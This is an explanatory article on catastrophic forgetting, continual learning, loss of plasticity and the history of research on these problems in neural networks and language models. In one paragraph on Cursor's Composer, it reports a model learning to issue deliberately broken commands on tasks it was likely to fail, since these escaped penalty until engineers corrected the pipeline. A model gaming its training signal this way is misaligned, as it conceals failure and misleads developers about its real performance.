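# Catastrophic forgetting and continual learning: a limit of neural networks, before and after scaling

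## What are catastrophic forgetting and continual learning?

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's sharp loss of earlier abilities when it trains on new material without the old. Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills over time while keeping the old ones, which people do without much thought and neural networks do badly. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the forgetting in 1989, in networks that were tiny by today's standards, and researchers have proposed remedies ever since. The subject reached a wider public in 2025. In June, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models' inability to learn continually was a major bottleneck to general intelligence, and people at the AI companies disputed how long it would last.

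### Weights, training and release

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences the next. The weights start out random, and training corrects them in small steps. The network produces an output for an example, a formula measures how far that output is from the desired one, and an algorithm calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have lowered the error. Each weight then moves a little in the better direction, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times with further examples. The resulting knowledge is spread over a great many weights rather than stored fact by fact in particular places, and a single weight usually contributes to many different facts.

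Developers train a large language model in phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of documents. They then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably, often using human ratings of its answers. Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller set of data. Companies also use it to adapt a general model to specific material, such as legal documents.

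Then the developer releases the model and the weights stop changing. The model uses these frozen weights to compute its answers, but answering doesn't alter them. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes current models as "largely static after their initial deployment", with a knowledge cutoff, a date after which the model is unaware of events. Google Research's post *The sleep framework* (October 2026) describes them in nearly the same words.

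Users can easily miss this because a chatbot may recall their name or last week's project. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains that the software stores such details in a separate database, which the model consults much as it would an attached file. Telling a model that it did a good job does not change its weights.

### What forgetting looks like

*Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Kemker, McClure and colleagues, 2017) begins with the example of a network that has been trained to name birds from photographs and now needs to recognise flowers too. Training it on flowers alone will typically make it lose its skill with birds, and training it only on a few new bird species can make it forget the original ones. The usual remedy is to mix all the old photographs with the new ones and train the network again, which works but is slow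 when there are millions of images.

Researchers put a number on the damage by testing the network on each task twice, once just after it has trained on that task and once at the end of the whole sequence. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of eight ways of updating a language model, uses a standard measure, backward transfer, which averages the change between the two tests over every task except the last. If $a_j$ is the accuracy on task $j$ in the first test, $b_j$ is the accuracy in the second, and there are $K$ tasks, then

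$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{(b_1-a_1)+(b_2-a_2)+\dots+(b_{K-1}-a_{K-1})}{K-1}.$$

Negative backward transfer means forgetting. A hypothetical network that named 80% of birds correctly before training on flowers and 30% afterwards would have a backward transfer of −50 points.

The same comparison includes a test on Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion weights. The model was updated three times, each time with 500 facts that had changed between successive copies of Wikipedia. Facts that had stayed the same throughout were left out of the updates and used to test for forgetting. One of the methods was a form of fine-tuning that pulls the model towards its own previous answers to limit forgetting. With this method, the model scored about 0.30 on the unchanged facts after the first update, on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 0.15 after the third. The starting score was low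 and this is one fairly small model, so the size of the drop may not apply to the largest systems.

A model's score on an old task can also fall while the model still has the knowledge it needs. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports evidence that this "spurious forgetting" accounts for part of the decline in fine-tuned language models. The model no longer tends to apply what it knows to the old kind of question, and this part of the decline is recoverable.

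### How people differ

People also forget, but seldom in this way. The writer of the Transformer article passed calculus twelve years earlier and expects to fail a calculus test today, but the skill faded slowly, and no single new subject erased it. Memory experiments show a similar pattern. According to *Stochastic consolidation of lifelong memory*, the chance that a person can retrieve a memory declines smoothly with its age and stays above zero even after decades.

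*An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* considers a network that has learned to recognise spoken words from a large body of speech. If the network is then trained on only one new word, its weights change rapidly and overwrite other words that depend on the same connections. A person, by contrast, can learn much of a new word quickly without losing the words they already know. *A complementary systems account of word learning* points out that the network can add the word safely only if it learns it slowly, mixed in with old ones. Mixing stored or generated old examples into new training is called replay, and it remains one of the main defences against forgetting.

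Behind all this is a conflict between two requirements, the stability-plasticity dilemma. A learner must be plastic, meaning that its connections can change enough to take in something new, and also stable, so that the change does not destroy what the connections already encode. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, describe both ways of failing. With too much plasticity the system constantly loses earlier knowledge, and with too much stability it cannot take in new knowledge efficiently. Freezing the weights gives perfect stability and no plasticity at all. Training hard on the newest data alone does roughly the reverse. (Loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn anything new after long training, is a different fault from forgetting.)

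Brains face the dilemma too, and the best-known explanation of how they cope is the theory of complementary learning systems. According to this theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records each new episode quickly, in patterns of activity that overlap little, so that one memory does not disturb the next. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly, in overlapping patterns, and extracts what many experiences have in common. Much of the transfer from the hippocampus to the neocortex seems to happen during sleep, when the brain replays recent experience. The theory inspired artificial networks with a fast memory and a slow one. However, it draws too sharp a line between the two systems. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* notes that people can learn general structure within minutes, and that the hippocampus appears to take part in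 this kind of learning, which the theory describes as slow.

The comparison helps to locate the gap in language models, though accounts differ on where it is. According to Transformer, the models lack anything that does the job of the hippocampus. Behrouz and colleagues argue that they do have a fast memory, the text in front of them, but lack the step that turns it into lasting knowledge. They compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. Their diagnosis seems to fit present systems better, since these take in new information readily and lose it when the session ends.

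### Three meanings of continual learning

"Continual learning" now refers to at least three different achievements, and much of the disagreement about whether AI has it comes from people meaning different ones.

In its classical meaning, continual learning is training on a sequence of tasks without forgetting. Tasks arrive one after another, each with its own data, and the network has little or no access to data from earlier tasks. The aim at step $k$ is to keep the total expected error low over all the tasks so far, $\sum_{i \le k}\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_i}[\mathcal{L}_i]$, where $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the data of task $i$ and $\mathcal{L}_i$ the error on it. Hou and colleagues observe that work in this tradition implicitly assumes that learning takes place in a training stage before release, that the weights hold what the system has learned, and that the weights change through small error-reducing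 corrections. None of these assumptions is essential to the broader goal of continual learning. A developer could succeed completely at the classical kind and still release a model with frozen weights.

**A deployed model can keep learning**, with its weights changing while people use it. The software company Cursor does something close to this with Composer, its coding model. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts the weights accordingly, and tests the new version for anything that has become significantly worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

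In the company's own trials, code edits by one version of Composer survived in users' projects 2.28% more often after this treatment, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest and averaged over many customers. Composer's weights still don't change between releases, and everyone who uses a given version gets the same ones, so it is not yet an assistant that learns one firm's habits by working there, though Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations. Behrouz and colleagues want to go further and remove the boundary between training and use, with a model that alternates between a waking phase, in which it takes in new data, and a sleeping phase, in which it consolidates them.

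**A system that improves with experience by any means.** On this view it does not matter where the improvement is stored. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents (systems that carry out work in several steps, using tools), gives a definition wide enough for every case. The learner has weights $\theta$ and a stored state $s$ outside them, such as notes or saved procedures. After experience $e$, an update rule $U$ produces new versions of both:

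$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n).$$

With frozen weights, the rule becomes $U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1})$. Only the stored state changes, but this still qualifies as learning under the definition. The benchmark's main experiments use only systems with frozen weights, which would have surprised a specialist in 2017.

Two mechanisms make such learning possible. In-context learning is adaptation to examples or feedback in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, with no change to the weights. For example, a user might show a model three correctly formatted invoices and ask for a fourth. The effects last only while the examples remain in the context window. Scaffolding, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around the model, such as notes, retrieval, stored skills and tools, that carries information from one session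 to the next. It places relevant parts of that information in the context window, where the model can adapt to them through in-context learning.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* reports a clear case of improvement by these means alone. The experimenters gave agents chains of linked chores in a Gmail environment, such as creating a label, renaming it, and then applying the renamed label to a particular email. A program checked the state of the application after each step, so an agent could not pass by claiming success. One agent ran on Qwen-32B, a larger relative of the model above, and its scaffolding kept a written playbook of procedures drawn from earlier attempts. On three-step chains, the playbook raised the success rate from 32.4% to 46.5% without any change to the model's weights. But success fell as the chains grew longer, and was close to zero at ten steps with or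 without the playbook.

The stability-plasticity dilemma also applies to written instructions, since editing them can spoil older advice much as changing a model's weights can spoil earlier learning. In another of these experiments, an automatic method rewrote a model's instructions to suit financial questions and raised its accuracy on them by almost 40%. When the method then revised the instructions for biology, nearly all of that gain disappeared.

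Changing a model's weights with experience is not necessary for improvement, and it can make the model's behaviour worse. For example, Cursor's pipeline at first discarded any example in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Training therefore favoured deliberately broken commands on tasks Composer was likely to fail, because these never earned a penalty. The engineers noticed the fault and corrected it.

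Researchers disagree about how these forms of learning should relate. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system can resolve the dilemma through well-managed memory, without continuously changing its weights. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) observes that most work on adapting agents assumes a frozen model, and calls for designs that combine learning in context with learning in the weights.

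None of the three meanings specifies how fast the learning must be. A new employee may need one correction to stop making a mistake, while a network may need thousands of examples. Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or attempt. It matters a great deal for learning on the job, which means getting better at a particular workplace's tasks by doing them and receiving feedback. A second quantity, the gain, measures learning separately from competence. It is a system's score with access to its earlier experience, minus its score when it starts each task afresh. A very capable model may do excellent work and still have a gain of zero, because experience does not improve its performance.

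That possibility makes it harder to judge the past several years of AI. Progress has come mainly from scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Scaling has produced systems that know more and can do more when they are released. Which of the three kinds of continual learning has it delivered?

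## Why does training on something new overwrite the old?

Neural networks forget because of the way they are ordinarily trained. Each update lowers the error on the examples the network has just processed. The calculation doesn't include earlier examples, although the network uses the same weights to answer those too. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) attributes forgetting to this sharing, because training on a second task changes weights that matter for the first. *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* points out that the problem can arise in any method that corrects shared weights using the current batch of data and ignores earlier batches.

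### Interference in a model with two weights

A model with two weights can show the effect. It takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Task A requires an output of 2 for the input (1,1), and the weights (1,1) solve it. Task B requires an output of 0 for the input (1,0). With weights (1,1), the model outputs 1 for this input, so it needs more training.

Let the error be half the squared difference between the actual and the required output, which for task B is $\tfrac12 w_1^2$. The second input is 0, so $w_2$ doesn't affect the output and training doesn't change it. If each training step moves a weight by a tenth of the slope of the error, $w_1$ goes from 1 to 0.9, then to 0.81, and eventually settles at 0. The weights are now (0,1). The model solves B, but its output for A has fallen from 2 to 1.

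When the model trains on both examples together, A's output drops below 2 as soon as $w_1$ drops below 1, and A's example then produces a correction that raises both weights. B's example keeps pushing $w_1$ down. The weights settle at (0,2), which solves both tasks. So the model could solve both tasks, and it lost A only because A's example was missing from the later training.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, detect the damage as it happens by comparing the gradients of the old and new tasks. A task's gradient is the list of slopes of its error, one for each weight. At every step, they compute the gradient on some stored examples from the old task, multiply it entry by entry with the new task's gradient, and add up the results. If the total is negative, the step that helps the new task will hurt the old one. In the two-weight model, the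 weights after one step on B are (0.9, 1). B's gradient is (0.9, 0) and A's is (−0.1, −0.1), so the total is −0.09.

The method, GEM, then replaces the step with the nearest one that does not raise the old error. Here the new step lowers $w_1$ and raises $w_2$ by the same amount, and the weights end at (0,1.9), very close to the joint solution. The remaining gap of 0.1 comes from the first step, when A's error was exactly zero. Its gradient was therefore also zero, so the test found no conflict and GEM left that step unchanged.

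In a deep network, the interference is uneven across layers. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on five categories of small photographs and then on five others. Afterwards they restored some layers to their values from before the second task. Restoring the layers nearest the output raised accuracy on the first task significantly more than restoring those nearest the input. Freezing the few layers nearest the input throughout the second task had little effect on how well the network learned it.

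### Why half-similar tasks interfere most

In several experiments, forgetting peaks when the new task is moderately similar to the old one, rather than growing steadily as the tasks become less alike.

Ramasesh and colleagues found two results that seemed to contradict each other. A classifier trained to tell two kinds of object apart, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when it then learned other objects than when it learned animals. But a classifier trained on two animals and two objects together, and then on two more objects, forgot its old object categories more than its old animal categories, so similarity seemed to increase forgetting. The researchers propose that similarity depends on how the network represents the images. Training on objects alone doesn't teach a network to represent animals differently, so even the animal task overlaps heavily with what it has learned. Training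 on both kinds at once separates their representations.

They made this precise with a simplified network that has fixed features $g_\mu$ and trains only the weights on top of them. Training on the new examples $x'$ changes the output for an old input $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\sum_{x'}\Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L(x')}{\partial f},\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x').$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\partial L(x')/\partial f$ measures how wrong the output for the new example is, and $\Theta$ measures how much the two inputs' features overlap. The damage is proportional to the overlap times the error. In the two-weight model, the features are the inputs themselves, so (1,1) and (1,0) have an overlap of $1\times1+1\times0=1$. The overlap of (1,1) and (1,−1) is 0, so training on (1,−1) cannot disturb task A.

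Forgetting peaks at intermediate overlap because it depends on the product of the overlap and the error on the new input. Suppose two inputs of length 1 have overlap $c$, and both require an output of 1. A model that starts with zero weights and learns the first input will output $c$ for the second, an error of $1-c$. Correcting that error shifts the answer to the first input by $c(1-c)$. The shift is zero if the inputs have nothing in common ($c=0$) or are identical ($c=1$), and it is largest, at 0.25, when $c$ is one half. Ramasesh and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs. They blended the old task's images and labels with those of a dissimilar task in varying proportions, and intermediate blends caused the most forgetting.

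The features in this simplified network stay fixed, but ordinary training changes them. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) let the features change by training a small "student" network to imitate two fixed "teacher" networks in turn. They could set the similarity of the tasks exactly and calculate the student's errors from equations. Forgetting again peaked at intermediate similarity when the two tasks depended on similar features.

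Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, then proposed a mechanism. In their student network, learning the first task occupies one of two internal units and leaves the other idle. If the second task is nearly the same, the student keeps using the occupied unit, which hardly needs to change. If the task is unrelated, training mostly brings the idle unit into use. If the tasks are moderately similar, training changes the occupied unit to suit the new task, which destroys the old skill, and uses the idle unit to make up the difference. The researchers also switched off each unit in turn in a small network that classified pictures of clothing, to see which task depended on it, and found signs of the same trade-off between reusing occupied units and bringing in idle ones.

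The peak does not always appear, and its explanation is still unsettled. Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, analyse two-layer networks that keep their original weights fixed and learn the second task through a small trainable addition. They report the peak for networks whose units have not yet specialised in the first task. This fits poorly with the hammer account, which assumes strong specialisation, though the two studies use different training methods. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) found no peak in its experiments, where forgetting rose as the later task shared fewer categories with the first. The difference may come from what each study means by similarity, since a later task that shares categories with the first also gives some practice on it.

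### Replay, penalties, extra capacity and distillation

**Replay** addresses the cause directly by putting old examples back into the training data. In the two-weight model, this amounts to the joint training that reached (0,2). Replay requires storage and computation, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored data grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Other versions keep only a small sample of the old data or train a second network to generate substitutes for it. With a small sample, the network can learn to fit the few stored examples perfectly while losing the rest of the task.

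**Penalties on changing important weights** need no old data. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced. While training on task B, it minimises

$$E_B(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_i^{A})^2 .$$

$E_B$ is the error on B, $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $w_i^{A}$ is its value at the end of training on A. $F_i$ estimates the weight's importance, meaning how sharply A's error rises when that weight moves, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. In effect, a spring ties each weight to its old value, and the springs on important weights are stiffer. The hope is that a network with far more weights than it needs will have a solution to B close to its solution to A.

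In the two-weight model, A's error is $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, which curves equally in both weights, so both have an importance of 1. With $\lambda=1$, EWC minimises $\tfrac12w_1^2+\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2+\tfrac12(w_2-1)^2$. The minimum is at (0.5,1), where the model outputs 1.5 for A instead of 2, and 0.5 for B instead of 0. For any $\lambda$, $w_1$ settles at $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and the two mistakes add up to 1, so adjusting $\lambda$ only moves the mistake from one task to the other. This is a small example of the stability-plasticity dilemma.

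Replay does better because A's example requires the weights to add up to 2, while the penalty records only their old values. Raising $w_2$ to 2 would exactly compensate for lowering $w_1$ to 0, but the penalty increases with any departure from 1. The full importance matrix, which has an entry for every pair of weights, does capture this compensation. Here all four entries are 1, and using them all would turn the penalty into $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-2)^2$ and recover (0,2). However, a network with a million weights has a trillion such entries. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) explain in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* that storing the matrix is infeasible, so EWC keeps only the diagonal entries and treats the weights as independent. They also point out that importance is usually estimated from the old task's gradients, which are nearly zero once the network has learned the task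 well, so the penalty can almost disappear.

The example somewhat understates how well EWC can work, because with two weights only one solution fits both tasks. If task A had instead required 1 for the input (0,1), $w_1$ would have had no importance for it, and EWC would have solved both tasks perfectly. In the student networks of Lee and colleagues, EWC kept the old task's error lower than replay did over a range of intermediate task similarities, even when replay paired every new example with an old one. In that range, resetting the network and training it on both tasks worked better than continuing from the first solution with replay. So old data does not help much if training starts from weights poorly suited to solving both tasks.

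**Added or separated capacity** keeps tasks from sharing the same trainable weights. A developer can freeze the weights that serve the old task and train others for the new one. *Continual deep reinforcement learning with task-agnostic policy distillation* describes progressive networks, in which each new task gets a separate network, or column, with connections from the earlier columns so that it can reuse what they have learned. The two-weight model could keep (1,1) for A and add a second pair, (0,1), for B. Such a model needs a way to select the right pair, and it grows with every task. Marchetta and colleagues avoid this growth by freezing the units that matter most to the first task and letting only the rest adapt. In their networks this greatly reduced forgetting and left performance on the second task intact, though the method presumably becomes harder to apply as spare units run out.

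**Distillation from the old model** preserves answers rather than weights. The developer keeps a copy of the network from before the update and penalises the new version for answering differently. The result depends on the inputs used for the comparison. In the two-weight model, the old copy answers 2 for the input (1,1), so distilling on that input is equivalent to replay and leads to (0,2). If only B's input is available, the old copy answers 1 where B requires 0, and weighting the two equally gives (0.5,1), the same result as EWC. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also object that holding old answers constant prevents the network from getting better at old tasks by learning new ones. The test on Wikipedia facts in the previous section used a related method.

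### Measuring forgetting

Comparing these remedies requires more than a single score. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after the network has trained on tasks 1 to $k$. Average accuracy is the mean over all the tasks so far:

$$A_k=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_{k,j}.$$

It gives overall competence, but a network can reach the same average by forgetting a lot or by learning poorly in the first place. Backward transfer takes the score just after training on a task as its starting point. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that this misses part of the loss, and measure forgetting from the best score the network ever had:

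$$f_j^k=\max_{l<k}a_{l,j}-a_{k,j}.$$

The network's forgetting is the average of $f_j^k$ over the earlier tasks. Suppose accuracy on task 1 is 0.7 after training on the first task, 0.8 after the second, 0.6 after the third and 0.5 after the fourth. Backward transfer for task 1 is −0.2, the change from the initial 0.7, while forgetting is 0.3, the drop from the peak of 0.8 reached after training on the second task.

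Alongside forgetting, researchers measure intransigence, the inability to learn the new task. It is the accuracy on that task of a reference network trained on all the data together, minus the accuracy of the continual learner just after learning it. Strong regularisation penalties reduce forgetting but raise intransigence. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) found that methods with less regularisation tended to do better on intransigence, and that plain fine-tuning, with no protection against forgetting, did best.

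Results from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato show why retaining old tasks and learning new ones both matter. They trained networks on twenty tasks, each using handwritten digits rotated by a fixed angle, with five passes through each task's data. An unprotected network finished with an average accuracy of 0.43 and a backward transfer (the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks after later training) of −0.40. Twenty separate networks, one per task, forgot nothing but averaged only 0.67, since each had a twentieth of the internal units and saw only its own task's data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) averaged 0.61. Gradient episodic memory (GEM) averaged 0.89 with a backward transfer of −0.02, matching a network trained on all the tasks shuffled together.

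The scores also depend on how much help the network gets at test time. Suppose it learns the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 9. In a multi-head test, the network is given the pair each digit comes from, so it chooses between two answers. In a single-head test, it chooses among all ten. Chaudhry and colleagues consider the single-head test much harder and more realistic, because the network must distinguish categories that it never trained on together.

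*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that a fall in accuracy is not the same as a loss of information. A model that learns a new prime minister's name will do worse on last year's test, even though the update is justified. A model can also lose other information while its accuracy stays level. On this view, forgetting should mean the loss of what the learner knew, whether or not a test detects it. The distinction is sensible, but accuracy is much easier to measure, and most of the evidence on forgetting consists of accuracy measurements.

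### Loss of plasticity

Intransigence in the tests above results from protecting old knowledge. Loss of plasticity occurs without any such protection, simply because a network has been training for a long time. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, Nature, 2024) is the most systematic demonstration of it.

One experiment turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. It trained on 1,200 images and was tested on 200 others from the same pair before moving on to the next. The 1,000 categories allowed about half a million pairs, so old tasks hardly ever came back and forgetting could not affect the scores. The tasks also stayed equally difficult on average, so falling scores could only mean that the network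 was learning less well. Well-tuned networks reached up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they performed about as well as a simple linear network or worse.

A further experiment added photographic categories five at a time until there were 100, and kept all the old categories in the training data. At first the network's earlier training helped it beat a network trained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories the advantage disappeared, and by the end it was 5% less accurate than the fresh network. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. The robot had both forgotten how to walk well and become unable to relearn it. Such experiments normally stop at about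 3 million steps, which may help explain why the problem received little attention.

In the networks that lost plasticity, the weights grew, which tends to slow learning, and the units became more alike, which left less variety to build on. Many units also died. The most common type of unit outputs zero whenever its combined input is negative. If this happens for every example, the slope for its incoming weights is also zero, so training cannot correct them. In one long series of digit tasks, up to a quarter of the units died. Larger networks lost less plasticity, but even those with 10,000 units per layer lost some over 150 tasks. Adam, the most widely used training algorithm, worsened the loss of plasticity. The changes in weights and units do not fully explain this loss, since dropout, a common technique that randomly switches units off during training, also worsened it without affecting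 any of them much.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. It keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the units it feeds:

$$u_i\leftarrow\beta u_i+(1-\beta)\,|h_i|\sum_k|w_{ik}|,$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output, $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights and $\beta$ is 0.99. Now and then the algorithm resets the lowest-scoring unit. The unit gets new random incoming weights, as at the start of training, while its outgoing weights become zero so that the network's present answers don't change. New units are exempt from replacement until they have had time to become useful. The replacement is very slow, and in a layer of 512 units the algorithm replaced about one every 200 updates.

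This method removed the loss entirely in the experiment with 100 categories and worked best in the ImageNet series. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, the network reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a network trained from scratch. Shrinking all the weights slightly at each step also helped a great deal, as did shrinking them while adding a little random noise. Both of these simpler methods were sensitive to their settings.

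Continual backpropagation does not address forgetting, as Dohare and colleagues acknowledge. It scores units using only current data, so it may replace a unit that an old task needs but the current one does not. They suggest a longer-term score that accounts for past usefulness.

Their results also apply only indirectly to language models. A systematic study of those would have taken too much computing, thousands of times more than training a single network. They expect little loss of plasticity when a model is trained once and fine-tuned a few times, as most language models are before release. The loss becomes a serious obstacle for a system that keeps learning for years.

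Later work has looked for the cause in the units themselves. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep networks do not lose plasticity if all their units are linear, meaning that each unit's output is proportional to its combined input. This points to nonlinear units as the cause, but ordinary networks need them because a linear network can learn only linear relationships, however many layers it has. The paper's goal is therefore a network close enough to linear to keep learning but nonlinear enough to learn complex relationships.

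## What did researchers claim about forgetting before 2020?

By the end of the 2010s, researchers had made three claims about forgetting that are easy to confuse. The mildest is that a network trained on tasks one after another forgets the earlier ones. A stronger claim is that ordinary training can't prevent this, so the field needs new methods. The strongest is that nobody will build a generally intelligent machine without solving forgetting. Researchers who studied the subject broadly accepted the mildest claim, and many wanted new methods. The strongest claim is much harder to find in print, and its best-known statement comes from a paper that also announced a remedy.

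### Networks that forgot their sums

McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989 with simple addition. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the field's first decade, reports their figures. A network trained on the 17 sums that include a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it answered all of them correctly. It then trained on the 17 sums that include a two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, its score on the earlier set fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later the score was 1%, and after 15 rounds the network answered none of the earlier sums correctly.

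In 1959, Barnes and Underwood asked volunteers to learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as *dax* and *regal*, and then a new adjective for each syllable. The volunteers forgot the original pairs fairly gradually, but when McCloskey and Cohen gave their network a similar exercise, it again lost the old pairs abruptly.

A year later, Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested networks the way psychologists test recognition memory, by having them study items in sequence and then checking what they had retained. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones, and according to French this happened in networks of various types and with inputs of different sizes. Ratcliff also found that the networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones, which one would expect to improve with more study, either fell or did not change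 in a consistent direction.

Researchers already knew that new learning disturbs old learning in such networks. McCloskey and Cohen complained that colleagues sometimes described the disturbance "as if it were mild and/or readily avoided". They thought this was perhaps why it had been studied so little.

Researchers disagreed about how much the networks had lost. The early experiments used a strict test that counted a whole item as forgotten if even one output unit was more than 0.5 away from its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. Networks that failed the strict test completely could often relearn very quickly, so their weights must still have held much of the old knowledge. Later work found cases of more severe loss, and most discussions since have used both measures.

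Animals may also forget in this way. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 seconds again. They were no faster at returning to 40 seconds than they had been at switching to 8. Rats that had learned both waiting times together could later switch quickly between them. French thinks it reasonable to conclude that learning the 8-second wait had completely overwritten the 40-second one, and points out that a simple neural network would produce almost the same results. If he is right, an animal can live with some catastrophic forgetting, although timing a meal is a narrow test of a rat's memory.

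### Was the architecture at fault, or the training?

In French's words, McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff suggested that there "might be a fundamental limitation" in networks that store everything in one set of shared weights. He compares their suggestion with Minsky and Papert's demonstration, twenty years earlier, that the simplest neural networks had fundamental limits. The suspicion was serious because shared weights also allow a network to generalise and to keep working when damaged, so removing the cause of forgetting could remove these benefits too.

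Others blamed the training procedure. Kortge (1990), in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, described catastrophic interference as a major criticism of networks trained in the usual way and proposed a different training rule. His networks learned to reproduce their input, so mismatches between input and output showed which parts of a pattern were new. He made larger corrections where the mismatch was larger, which reduced forgetting. French traced most forgetting to overlap between the internal patterns that represent old and new items. When there were not too many items, he reduced forgetting significantly by training networks to use only a few units for each one.

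This remedy had drawbacks, because networks that use few units per item generalise less well and are worse at telling items apart. Sharkey and Sharkey also described an opposite failure, which they called catastrophic remembering. Some networks classify a pattern as familiar if they can reproduce it accurately. After learning a great many patterns, such a network can reproduce almost anything, so it classifies new patterns as familiar too. French wrote that there was no immediate solution for networks of this type.

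A few researchers thought the risk of forgetting depended on the material being learned. Brousse and Smolensky argued in 1989 that networks could largely overcome forgetting in domains built from recombined parts, such as language. In 1993, McRae and Hetherington trained a network on random samples from a highly structured domain before the experiment, and its later learning showed no catastrophic interference. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a report on a 1993 workshop, describes Hetherington's technique as prior training on a large body of items of the same type.

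French explains the result by the regularity of the domain. A network trained on a fair sample of it has already learned most of the patterns, so new items look much like old ones and require little change to the network. Arbitrary pairs such as *dax* and *regal* have no such regularities to learn. The earlier training was a small-scale form of pre-training, and the result suggested that broad earlier experience could protect a network from forgetting without a special algorithm.

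At the end of his review, French wrote that modelling how people learn would require a solution to catastrophic forgetting. One possibility was a pair of networks in constant contact, one for new information and the other for long-term storage, but he thought it "far from obvious" that this was the only way. He called for new methods so that networks would be realistic models of human memory, and his argument did not involve general machine intelligence.

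Catastrophic forgetting received little attention for several years after deep learning revived in 2006. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) returned to it with more systematic experiments in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*. They trained networks on an old task and then a new one, using three pairs of tasks. In one pair, both tasks were to recognise handwritten digits, but with the pixels shuffled into a different order for each task. In another, the network judged whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative, first for one category of product and then for another. The last pair combined a review task with a digit task. For each pair, they compared two training methods and four types of unit, with 25 random settings for every combination, which made 200 networks per pair.

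Training with dropout worked best on all three pairs, both for remembering the old task and for learning the new one. However, the experiment was somewhat lenient, because training on the new task continued until the combined error on both tasks stopped improving. Measuring that error requires examples of the old task, which a system that had discarded its old data would not have.

Goodfellow and colleagues reported a widespread belief that forgetting was a serious problem, but they wrote that "it is acceptable for our learning algorithms to suffer from forgetting", though these may need complementary algorithms to reduce the loss. They drew this idea from the brain, where replay from the hippocampus seems to reduce forgetting in the neocortex. They also pointed out that forgetting isn't unique to neural networks. A support vector machine, a standard method of classification, always finishes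 training on a new task in the same state, whatever it learned before, so it forgets the old task completely.

### The step to general intelligence

In December 2016, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, nearly all of them at the London AI laboratory DeepMind, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method that holds important weights near their old values. They wrote in the same paper that the lack of algorithms for continual learning "remains a key barrier to the development of artificial general intelligence".

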